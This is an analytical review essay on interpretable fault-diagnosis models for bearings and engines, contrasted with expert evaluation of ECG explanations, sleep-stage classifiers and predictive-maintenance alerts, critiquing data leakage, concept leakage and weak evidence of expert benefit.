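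Li and colleagues cut two minutes of bearing vibration per condition into pieces of 1,000 samples and divided the pieces at random. Because this is a segment-wise split, the scores don't apply to new bearings. The network has 45,101 ordinary weights behind its 200 readable numbers.

### Filters with a learned frequency

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, made the fitted number a frequency. Their simplest filter is

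$$\psi_f[n]=e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{n}{\sigma N_c}\right)^2}e^{j2\pi fn},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of filters in the layer, $\sigma$ is 0.52, and $f$ is the only number that training changes. It is in cycles per sample, so an engineer multiplies it by the sampling rate. At 12,000 samples per second, $f=0.283$ means 3,400 Hz.

The layer applies the real and imaginary parts of the filter separately and takes the magnitude of the result. The output is the strength of the vibration near $f$ at each moment, as in a short-time Fourier transform. With only the real part, as in WaveletKernelNet, the output also depends on phase and can be zero even when the vibration is strong.

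To see what the layer had learned, Chen and colleagues averaged the Fourier transforms of the trained filters and compared the resulting curve with the spectrum of the data. Most of the energy in their Case Western signals lay in four bands. The curve had peaks in all four, and two more at high frequencies where the signals had little energy. When they used chirplets, filters whose frequency rises or falls within the window, the curve had peaks only in the four bands. According to Chen and colleagues, a chirplet that does not match a useful band can widen its frequency range, so it no longer shows up as a peak. They call the chirplet the most interpretable version, though part of its advantage is that filters without a use disappear from the plot.

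Peaks at the strongest frequencies don't show that the network detects damage, because a network that relied on strong frequencies from the rig would have them too. The SKF networks of Liefstingh and colleagues also relied on strong bands, which may have come from the rig and its assembly.

The filters are also too broad for the plots to rule much out. For the plots, Chen and colleagues used only eight filters, each 15 samples long. At 12,000 samples per second, the response of such a filter has a standard deviation of about 460 Hz, so eight of them can cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 6,000 Hz. The highest accuracies came from networks with 64 or 128 filters, which nobody examined in this way.

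The layers after the eight frequencies contain about 183,000 ordinary weights. A peak shows that a frequency reaches those layers, but the network's output may not depend on it. Chen and colleagues relied on the plots, though they could have removed one band at a time from the signals and measured the drop in accuracy.

Their results suggest a small trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They put the new layer in front of three standard networks and trained each with three kinds of filter. The complex Morlet wavelet was the most accurate with every network (99.0%, 99.9% and 99.96%), and the chirplet was the least accurate (94.3%, 97.8% and 98.8%). They ranked the filters in the reverse order for interpretability, because the frequency curve of the Morlet version hardly changed in training.

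These scores also came from random splits, with 60% of the segments used for training. On recordings of a bearing from a spacecraft flywheel, the plain network scored 87.3% and the best version of the new network scored 98.3%. Adding one ordinary layer to the plain network raised its score to about 93%, so roughly half of the improvement needed no signal processing. Training with 128 frequency filters took about 400 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for the plain network.

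Alfeo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021), in *Degradation Stage Classification via Interpretable Feature Learning*, learned features separately from each sensor and each transform of its signal, then grouped recordings by those features. They gave the classifier only the features whose groups best matched the known stages of wear. An engineer can check the ranking of features to see, for example, whether the Fourier transform of the vibration mattered more than the temperature. This check is coarse, because the learned features within each transform are unnamed.

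### Statistics with a learned exponent

Kumar (2026), in *Parametric Generalized Adaptive Moment Features (PG-AMF) for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, starts from the statistics that engineers already use. The basic feature is

$$f_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t|^{\alpha_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of samples and training adjusts the exponent $\alpha_i$. For a signal with a mean of zero, an exponent of 2 gives the mean square, and its square root is the RMS. An exponent of 4 gives the top half of the kurtosis formula, so dividing it by the square of the first value gives the kurtosis.

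In the earlier example of 990 samples of size 1 and ten of size 10, the feature is 1.99 for an exponent of 2, 10.99 for 3 and 100.99 for 4. The higher the exponent, the more the feature depends on the ten spikes.

Without division by the squared variance, the fourth-power feature is not kurtosis, because doubling every sample multiplies the feature by 16 but leaves kurtosis unchanged. Kumar describes scaling every segment to a variance of 1, which would make the two equal. But the RMS would then also be 1 for every segment and couldn't distinguish any faults, whereas the RMS from the second sensor separated the classes better than any other fixed feature in the study. The signals must therefore have kept some differences in amplitude, at least for the fixed features. If the learned features used the same signals, those with high exponents depend on both amplitude and spikiness.

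Kumar used ten exponents for each of three kinds of feature on each of two sensors. The second kind keeps the sign of each sample, and the third subtracts the signal's mean first. During training, a penalty pushed apart any two exponents closer than 0.1. The exponents started between 1 and 2 and ended between 1.05 and 4.47.

Kumar points out that this range includes the orders of RMS (2) and kurtosis (4), and suggests that maintenance engineers could inspect the exponents to confirm that the model uses meaningful statistics. No engineer did so in the study. The exponents were spread almost evenly over the range, and any ten evenly spread exponents would include values near 2 and 4, whatever the fault. The exponents for the two sensors were nearly identical, although the sensors measured in different directions. The penalty and the starting values may therefore have shaped the exponents more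 than the damage did.

The exponents don't show which features the classifier relied on either, because a matrix of fitted weights mixes the two sensors and a small neural network then classifies the result. Kumar acknowledges that the matrix has no direct physical interpretation. None of the features can reveal a fault frequency, because they don't depend on the order of the samples.

The test used recordings of a gearbox running at a single speed, with either a healthy bearing, one of three single faults or a combined fault. The competing model received six fixed features per sensor: RMS, kurtosis, skewness, crest factor, variance and peak-to-peak amplitude.

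| Test | Fixed features | Learned exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out segments | 96.0% | 100% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 96.8% | 99.5% |

The first gap is six segments. It may not come from the learned exponents, because the new model also had 60 features instead of 12, a different training objective and the step that mixes the sensors. Kumar does not report testing the same network with ten fixed exponents per kind of feature, which would have isolated the benefit of learning them.

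Neighbouring segments also shared half their samples. Each class had enough recorded signal for about 570 segments, and Kumar used 200 of them. If Kumar picked these at random, about 40% of the test segments overlapped with a training segment. The study therefore doesn't show how either model would perform on another bearing.

### Predicting the condition of each part first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named facts, called concepts, and calculates its final answer from them. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of these models by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), describes the concepts as ideally understandable to people. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), applies the idea to predicting the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines. Its four concepts are whether each of the fan, high-pressure compressor, high-pressure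 turbine and low-pressure turbine is damaged.

A convolutional network reads 500 seconds of sensor data and produces an activation between 0 and 1 for each part. A single linear layer then turns the activations into remaining life, in flights. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(c,\hat c),$$

where the first term is the squared error in remaining life and the second penalises wrong activations. Forest and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

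An engineer can correct a model like this while it is in use. Suppose the last layer computes the remaining life as 70 flights minus 40 times the activation for the low-pressure turbine. At an activation of 0.6, the estimate is 46 flights. If an inspection confirms that the turbine is damaged, the engineer sets the activation to 1, and the estimate falls to 30 flights. Forest and colleagues propose an inspection whenever an activation passes 0.5. Once a fault is confirmed, its activation stays at 1 for all later flights, because a part doesn't repair itself.

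They trained the models on 24 engines and tested them on 16 others, so the results apply to new engines, though from the same simulator. The table lists the RMSE in flights.

| Model | What the life estimate uses | Error | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Unnamed features | 6.79 | – |
| Ordinary network that also predicts damage | Unnamed features | 6.27 | – |
| Boolean bottleneck | Four yes-or-no values | 12.50 | 13.59 |
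| Fuzzy bottleneck | Four values from 0 to 1 | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | Four values and 60 unnamed numbers | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding model | 16 numbers for each part | 6.15 | 5.96 |

Forest and colleagues conclude that interpretability costs no significant accuracy, but their table supports this only for models that carry extra unnamed numbers. When the estimate depended on the four activations alone, its error was 19% higher than the ordinary network's if the activations ranged from 0 to 1, and 84% higher if they were yes-or-no values, which can't show how far the damage has advanced.

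The concept embedding model replaces each activation with a list of 16 numbers. For each part, the network produces one list for "damaged" ($c^+$) and one for "healthy" ($c^-$), and mixes them according to the predicted probability of damage $p$:

$$\hat c=p\,c^++(1-p)\,c^-.$$

Both lists depend on the sensor data, so they can carry information about remaining life whether or not the part is damaged. This happened in an experiment where the fan was the only concept. On an engine with a damaged turbine, the model correctly left the fan inactive and still predicted the remaining life accurately. Forest and colleagues present this as robustness to missing labels, but it is a problem for an engineer because the stated condition of the fan had nothing to do with the prediction.

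The fuzzy bottleneck failed in another way in the same experiment. The activation for the healthy fan rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the engine wore out, because this improved the life estimate. Researchers call this concept leakage. An engineer watching that activation would have wrongly suspected a fault in the fan.

Leakage may also explain why corrections made the fuzzy model worse. If an activation of 0.6 stands for a certain amount of wear, changing it to 1 erases that information. The corrections improved the hybrid and embedding models by only 3 to 4%. Because they only raise activations, they can only lower an estimate. They also happen only after the model raises an alarm, so they can't account for damage it misses. The simulator supplied every inspection result, so no engineer took part.

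The method also needs a label for every part in every stretch of training data. The simulator records how much each part has degraded, and Forest and colleagues counted a part as damaged once its degradation passed a fixed threshold. They suggest that in practice engineers could find the failed part by inspecting the engine after a failure. But the inspection would show only the final condition, so someone would still have to decide when the damage began. Published estimates of when damage began disagree for one IMS bearing, and even the final condition of the PRONOSTIA bearings is unknown.

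When an engine had two damaged turbines, the models usually recognised only the worse fault, and the embedding model's accuracy on the condition of the parts fell from 96% to 84%.

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a method that forms its concepts by grouping patterns in the recordings, so nobody has to label them in advance. An engineer would still have to work out what each group means. Nie, Wang and Su (2026), in *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*, divided a model's internal state into one part for wear and one for operating conditions. Their model predicted future sensor readings more accurately than a standard recurrent network (RMSE 0.227 against 0.244), but it predicted remaining life less accurately.

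### Diagnoses with physical evidence

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (July 2026) leaves the network opaque and instead has the engineer check the fault frequency that it predicts. Adding this output and another that marks impacts changed accuracy by only −0.17 to +0.16 percentage points across four network types on the Paderborn data.

The researchers stretched or compressed half of the training segments in time, by a factor of up to 1.25, and changed the correct frequency to match. This was meant to make the network less likely to memorize one frequency for each type of fault.

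But this also changes the pitch of the ringing. When a segment is compressed by a factor of 1.25, the impacts come 1.25 times as often, and ringing at 4,000 Hz moves to 5,000 Hz. A network could therefore recognise the fault, estimate the compression from the pitch and output the right frequency without measuring the time between impacts. This method would fail when a real shaft speeds up, because the impacts come faster but the metal rings at the same pitch.

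Results on a data set with three real shaft speeds are some evidence that the network does better than a lookup. Its average error was 6.1 Hz, compared with 9.4 Hz for the best single guess for each type of fault. The network must therefore have used some information about speed, though it could have got this by recognising the recording. The segments overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them 60:20:20 between training, validation and test data. If the division was random, about 84% of the test segments shared samples with a training segment. In the Paderborn data, too, all 15 bearings could appear in both the training and test data, and all the damage was artificial.

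The second output marks where impacts occur. Its training labels come from a formula that smooths the envelope and marks peaks more than 1.5 times as high as its mean. An engineer could apply this formula to the signal without a network. The formula also marks peaks in healthy bearings, and there is no evidence that the classifier uses the marked peaks.

A language model then turns the network's outputs into a maintenance report. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 498 example reports from these outputs. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on about 300 of them and kept 200 for testing. Before fine-tuning, 10 to 12% of the language model's reports contained claims unsupported by the outputs, including invented estimates of remaining life, despite instructions not to include them. Fine-tuning reduced the share to 2%.

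A report can accurately describe the network's outputs and still be wrong about the bearing. Fine-tuning made the reports more confident. The study counted a request for further checks as a mistake if the network's confidence was above 0.99 and the frequencies agreed closely. This rule is reasonable for bearings like those in training, but on a new bearing the request could be the most useful sentence in the report. Three evaluators with experience of vibration analysis rated the reports but did not use them to decide whether a bearing was damaged.

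Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a study from June 2026, put physical features at the start of the process. Their system works in three stages:

1. A program computes 81 features, including energy at the fault frequencies, and writes them out as text. A language model with 6.2 billion weights reads the text and picks a fault.
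2. A smaller model reads eight overlapping pieces of the raw signal and gives some more weight than others, depending on the first answer.
3. A third model combines the features with the raw pieces. In training, it also receives scores for how closely the features match stored fault patterns.

Although all three are language models, none of them writes an explanation. Each ends in a layer that outputs a fault type.

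The 81 features are also harder to interpret than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that each one corresponds to a particular source of faults. Only 24 are basic measurements. Another 24 are squares of these, 10 are products of two features, and 23 are higher-order statistics. An engineer would struggle to say what the square of a spectral energy should be for a damaged inner race.

Averaged over four data sets, accuracy rose from 94.3% with the features alone to 97.9% in the second stage and 98.5% in the third. On the data with three shaft speeds, it rose from 89.7% to 99.8% when the system began to use the raw signal. Wang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the physical knowledge behind the weights in the second stage, but that knowledge is doubtful. For a suspected inner-race fault, the system gives the middle pieces more weight, but a recording starts at an arbitrary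 moment, so its middle has no special connection with the inner race. For an outer-race fault, the weights rise and fall across the recording to represent the bearing's loaded zone, but that pattern belongs to inner-race faults.

Wang and colleagues also used gradients to measure how much each input contributed to the final decision. The raw pieces accounted for 72% of the total for outer-race faults and 80% for ball faults. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with 10%, the share each input would have if all ten counted equally, and conclude that the raw signal dominates. But eight of the ten inputs are raw pieces. If the percentages are totals for all eight, the raw pieces contributed no more than the 80% they would have with equal shares. The single input for the 81 features accounted for 25% on outer-race faults, two and a half times an equal share. By this measure, the readable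 features mattered more than they conclude, at least for that fault.

The accuracy figures come from cross-validation within each data set, which Wang and colleagues name as the main limitation. They don't report keeping bearings separate between training and test data, and no engineer examined the features or the decisions.

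## What happens when human experts judge the models

Decker and colleagues judged bearing networks using a list of frequencies instead of an engineer. Heart recordings give better evidence of what expert checking achieves, because doctors learn to read these signals by eye and researchers in several studies have shown them a network's explanations.

An expert who sees a model's features or explanations may find them plausible, trust the model more, or catch more of its mistakes. Papers often report one of these outcomes as if it implied the others. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 recordings. A doctor who sees its explanations corrects six of the ten errors but also overrules nine correct answers, and ends up right on 87, three fewer than if the doctor had accepted every answer. Researchers can only find this out if they include recordings that the model gets wrong and count both the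 errors that experts correct and the correct answers they overrule.

### Programs that read heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 leads, or signals, that show the same heartbeats from different angles. In each beat, a small P wave accompanies the contraction of the upper chambers, a tall spike called the QRS complex accompanies the contraction of the lower ones, and a T wave marks their recovery. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, rises in some heart attacks.

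Most commercial programs that read ECGs apply known criteria for each disease, according to *Explainable AI for ECGs*, a summary by Hughes, Olgin and colleagues of their 2021 study in *JAMA Cardiology*. They compared one such program, MUSE from GE Healthcare, with a convolutional network. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied about a million recordings, including those used to train the network. Three electrophysiologists, who specialise in heart rhythm, agreed on a diagnosis for each recording in a test set. Measured against those diagnoses, the network had a higher average F1 than both MUSE and the hospital's cardiologists in all five categories of diagnosis. The cardiologists did better on some individual diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers (F1 of 0.881 against the network's 0.847).

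Learned features therefore beat hand-written criteria here, but the two systems differ in more than their features. MUSE applies fixed rules, while the network learned from the same hospital's diagnoses. A classifier trained on hand-crafted features from the same recordings would have been a closer comparison. The network also learned from far more patients than there are bearings in any bearing data set.

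### Explanations that look right to a specialist

Hughes and colleagues used LIME to highlight the parts of an ECG that led to each of the network's diagnoses. In many cases these were the segments where doctors look for the disease, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned patterns that "make sense". This conclusion rests on their own reading of the highlights, because the three electrophysiologists supplied diagnoses and did not judge them.

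*Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* (Gliner, Levy and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a network's explanations match doctors' judgement. The network reads photographs of printed ECGs, and the explanation marks the pixels where a small change would most affect its output. Three electrophysiologists marked the features they would use to recognise premature ventricular contractions (extra beats that start in the lower chambers) and atrial flutter (a fast rhythm with a saw-tooth pattern). The average correlation between the doctors' marks and the network's was 0.94 ± 0.03 for the extra beats and 0.96 ± 0.1 for flutter.

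The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. No correlation can exceed 1, so if the 0.1 is a standard deviation, at least one flutter image must have scored roughly 0.7 or lower. An extra beat also stands out from its neighbours, so a method that marked any unusual beat could score well whatever the network relied on. Gliner and colleagues compared the marks but did not measure whether the doctors trusted the network more or diagnosed better with its help.

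One of their observations does bear on catching errors. When they added shadows to the images, the network became less accurate, and its explanation of right bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's wiring) became wrong. After they extended and retrained the network, the highlights returned to the features that doctors use. If explanations also go wrong on the recordings that a network misreads, a doctor could treat a strange highlight as a warning. To test this, doctors would have to review recordings without knowing which ones the network had misread.

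An attribution map that looks sensible to an expert may also be partly due to chance. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to networks that detect nine ECG diagnoses. They trained each network ten times on the same data with different random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 95% for every diagnosis, but for most methods, maps of the same recording from two such networks correlated at only 0.41 to 0.65 on average. Maps from different methods applied to the same network often agreed even less. A cardiologist who approves one map is therefore approving only one of several that equally good networks would produce for the same recording.

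SmoothGrad produced the most consistent maps, with a correlation of 0.82. But its maps, like those of two other methods, still somewhat resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues replaced all the convolutional weights of one network with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing about disease, so some of SmoothGrad's consistency must come from the shape of the ECG.

Specialists can also be wrong about what a network must be using. Cardiologists work out heart rate from the interval between beats, but the networks in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021) estimated it fairly well from other features. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a network measured what an expert would have. The same doubt applies to bearing networks that output the right fault frequency.

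In many studies, no expert checks the model's explanations. *ECG-XPLAIM*, a study of a network for heart rhythm, cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology by Salih and colleagues. In that review, 11% of the studies involved clinicians in judging the explanations and 43% didn't assess them at all. An expert check can also rest on one person's opinion. In *MM-GradCAM* (2026), a single cardiologist evaluated the maps, and the abstract treats this as verification of the model's interpretability.

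### When doctors trust a model more or less

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores. Each report explained why a network had classified a heartbeat as normal or abnormal. Eleven agreed that the reports increase trust in the model, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Their opinions were based on a few representative heartbeats. The study did not measure trust before and after the cardiologists read the reports, and its survey can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong classification.

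Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, asked about explanations and predictions separately. Three clinicians read ECGs from 100 patients with chest pain and judged how likely a heart attack caused by a blocked artery was. They then saw maps of the parts of the ECGs that had influenced a convolutional network doing the same task, and gave ratings from −3 to +3.

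| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Are the maps clinically relevant? | 0.96 |
| Do the maps help to identify or rule out a heart attack? | 0.66 |
| How confident are you in the network's predictions? | 1.71 |

The clinicians trusted the predictions more than they valued the explanations. They complained that the maps often emphasised two leads (I and aVL) even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. Such omissions could be a reason to doubt the network, but the clinicians' average confidence stayed well above zero. Their confidence was reasonable, because the network was about as accurate as their combined judgement (AUROC of 87.2% against 85.5%). However, they gave their diagnoses before they saw the maps, so these figures can't show whether the maps would have improved those diagnoses.

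*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which physicians' trust fell. The study's network predicts a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors can't do by eye, and it was right for 74% of the test recordings. Two physicians with experience in general and internal medicine looked at Grad-CAM heat maps in recorded interviews. They also wrote independent assessments of maps that the researchers had selected from the network's most certain predictions.

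The physicians expected the network to react to the same part of every heartbeat, as they would, but most of the maps marked different parts in different beats. Neither physician found a feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas, although earlier research had pointed to the falling side of the tallest wave. The maps for women were mostly dark, and the physicians guessed that the network had learned a pattern for men and classified everyone else as female. After the interviews, the physicians had less confidence in the network and asked for its predicted probabilities and the make-up of the training data.

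This loss of trust is hard to interpret. Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method. If they are right, the physicians lost confidence in the network because of a defect in the method used to explain it. If the network had learned noise from poor recordings, as the physicians suspected, the loss was justified. We can't tell from the interviews which is true, and the physicians had nothing to compare the maps with because doctors have no rule of their own for this task. Engineers face the same difficulty with bearing faults that leave no peak at the fault frequency.

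Doctors may not want explanations if a model is accurate. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, from junior doctors to consultants. Most did not trust the programs that now print a diagnosis on an ECG. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and a consultant in emergency medicine said that ignoring them is almost the first thing trainees learn. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a monitor reported a major heart attack that they couldn't find in the trace.

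These programs mostly apply known medical criteria, so in principle a doctor could check their reasoning, but clinicians distrusted them because they had seen too many mistakes. One clinician also pointed out that the programs are already black boxes in practice, since they don't show how they reach a conclusion. A rule with a clear physical meaning helps only if the clinician can see which rule the program applied and to which part of the signal.

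Most of the clinicians said they would accept a future system without knowing how it works, provided it was accurate. One said they were too overwhelmed in practice to want more information. Others preferred to see the relevant parts of the trace highlighted, partly to train junior colleagues. Relying on accuracy alone is safe only if the accuracy figures are reliable. In the research on bearings, networks reached 99% accuracy in tests with data leakage but did little better than guessing on new bearings.

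### Whether explanations help experts catch errors

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) discuss the study by Arends and colleagues in a June letter, *From signal to bedside*. They argue that evaluators should keep three kinds of evidence apart: how accurate the model is, how faithfully an explanation reflects it, and how the explanation affects a doctor's decisions. For ECGs, they call the effect on decisions "largely unexplored". They worry that a convincing heat map could strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first suggestion one hears, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

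One proposal is to run randomised reader studies in which some doctors see only the model's predictions and others also see explanations. Researchers would compare the doctors' accuracy, how well their confidence matches how often they are right, and how often they override the model's errors. The 2026 review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians tend to use ECG heat maps as reassurance after the fact, and that the maps seldom change how they treat a patient.

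A study cannot test whether experts would catch a model's errors if it includes only cases the model got right. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven fourth-year medical students compared explanations from two ECG models, which both justify a diagnosis by showing a similar stretch of a stored recording. The researchers chose 20 cases, five for each of four diagnoses, all of which both models had classified correctly. This was a sensible way to compare the quality of explanations separately from accuracy, but it meant the study could not show whether a bad explanation would have alerted the students to a wrong diagnosis.

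The clearest measurement comes from medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps, so most of the improvement came from the predictions. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

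The last two results are consistent if explanations changed few decisions. If every change either corrected an error or introduced one, 100 changes would bring 69 corrections and 31 new errors, a net gain of 38. An improvement of 0.8 percentage points would then need changes in only about 2% of decisions. The same review found that doctors in other studies generally rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. Questionnaires about trust would therefore have made the explanations look much better than the surgeons' accuracy did.

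Experts can endorse a model's features without any measured benefit to patients from that endorsement. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2023) reports a model that outperformed practising clinicians and commercial programs in a study of 7,313 patients. Combined with the judgement of emergency staff, its risk score helped to correctly reclassify one in three patients with chest pain. Clinical experts also validated the ECG features behind the model and found plausible links to heart damage. The improved classification is evidence for the risk score, and the experts' approval is another reason to expect the score to work elsewhere. However, the study's main results don't show how much staff would gain from seeing those features.

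### Sleep recordings

Sleep research has a cleaner comparison between hand-crafted and learned features than bearing research does. In a sleep laboratory, sensors record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension through the night. A trained scorer assigns each 30-second stretch to one of five stages: wake, REM sleep, and the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3 (the deepest). Scoring one night can take up to two hours.

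Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, computed 131 hand-crafted features from two brain-wave signals, one eye signal and one muscle signal. They computed these features for each 30-second stretch, the two stretches before it, the two after it, and three longer windows that contain it, giving 8 × 131 = 1,048 features. They passed these to two simple classifiers, logistic regression and CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. No person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifiers could not succeed by recognising people from the training data.

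The table compares the better classifier's macro F1 with that of the best published network trained on the same data set without pretraining.

| Data set | People | Hand-crafted features | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, small cassette set | 20 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Sleep-EDF, full cassette set | 78 | 0.775 | at least 0.779 |
| Sleep-EDF, telemetry set | 22 | 0.795 | 0.786 |
| MASS SS3 | 62 | 0.817 | 0.847 |

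Hand-crafted features matched or beat the networks on the two small sets and fell behind on the two larger ones, by three points on MASS, as one would expect if networks need data from more people. The abstract gives a score of 0.810 on the small cassette set, which would put the features just ahead of the best network. But that model trained on 58 other people from the full set, while the network trained on only 19 in each round. The features also had the advantage of including the muscle signal, which the best network on that set did not receive. Without it, logistic regression scored 0.803.

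Differences of this size may matter little in practice. Two human scorers agree on about 83% of stretches, and a scorer who repeats the work agrees with their own first attempt on about 90%. The simple classifiers matched the recorded stages 86 to 87% of the time on the small cassette set and on MASS, about as often as a second scorer would. The correct answer for sleep is itself an expert's opinion, unlike the damage in a failed bearing, which someone can see by taking the part out. A sleep model can therefore gain points by imitating one scorer's habits.

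Scorers could check some of the 131 features. The share of brain-wave power below 4 Hz, for example, reflects the slow waves that scorers use to recognise deep sleep. Others would mean little to them, such as the fractal dimension of an eye signal or an entropy computed with 60 bins. The fitted model is also hard to read as a whole. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight for each of the five stages, 5,240 weights in all, and it can split a feature's influence arbitrarily among overlapping windows.

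Van Der Donckt and colleagues compressed the features into two weighted mixtures and plotted the result, but they did not ask scorers to examine the features. One axis seemed to follow the depth of sleep, with REM close to wake and N3 furthest away. N1 was scattered over the plot, and human scorers also often disagree on this stage (63% agreement). The pattern is reassuring about the features as a group, but it does not explain why the model assigned a particular stretch to N2. The paper argues that simple models could ease adoption in clinics because doctors are sceptical of black boxes, but this remains a prediction until scorers work with such a model.

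### False alerts in maintenance

Clinicians learned to ignore ECG programs because of false alarms, and maintenance staff have similar reasons to ignore a model. Suppose 10 of a plant's 1,000 bearings have inner-race damage. A network that performed like Vieira and colleagues' best one on the Ottawa bearings, catching 90% of these faults with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, would flag 9 damaged bearings and about 64 others, so about one alert in eight would be correct. With the 24% false-alarm rate of their Paderborn network, about one alert in 27 would be correct. A mechanic who dismissed every alert would usually be right but would miss all the damaged bearings.

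Aircraft makers have to manage this problem across thousands of alerts. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, a 2025 Boeing paper by Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes how to manage an alert from proposal to retirement. It recommends tracking how many alerts the system sends, and how many operators act on, per flight cycle of the fleet. An alert counts as good if operators mostly accept it and complete the work, and as bad if they reject it or let it expire.

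Whether operators act on an alert is a practical measure of trust, because it records what they do instead of what they say in a survey. But it doesn't measure whether they are right, since they may act on a false alert or reject a correct one. Sindewald and colleagues note that a shortage of spare parts can also make a good alert look bad. They compute precision and recall only for the alerts with the worst record of use, so they could miss an alert that operators trust too much.

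They warn that operators grow tired and distrustful if a company never retires outdated alerts, though they give no figures. Their example is a valve that regulates cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. Warning lights linked to the valve had become a leading cause of disrupted schedules, and the supplier found that a torn seal was usually responsible. Engineers then built an alert that detects the start of the tear from flight recordings. The recordings take a day or two to arrive, so the engineers added a version that runs on board. Later, the supplier changed the valve so that the seal rarely causes failures. The alert is now obsolete for modified valves, and Boeing is switching it off for airlines that report having made the change, a process that has taken years.

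Because Boeing's engineers knew that the alert detects a torn seal, they could tell, before false alerts piled up, which valves no longer need it. With a network that relied on unnamed learned features, they would probably have had to learn this from the false alerts. Airlines now want an alert for the modified valve, but its failures have no cause as clear as the torn seal. The engineers expect to need a new measurement, the current in the valve's motor.

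Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) describes maintenance companies changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

Sindewald and colleagues don't measure whether an explanation helps a mechanic recognise a false alert, and neither do Banerjee, Lee, Liefstingh, Decker and their colleagues in their vibration studies. Airlines already hold much of the data needed to test this. They could count the rejected alerts on parts that later failed and the accepted alerts on parts that turned out to be sound, then compare these counts between mechanics who saw the reason for an alert and mechanics who saw only the alert. But according to Sindewald and colleagues, records of removed parts and logbook entries aren't always available.
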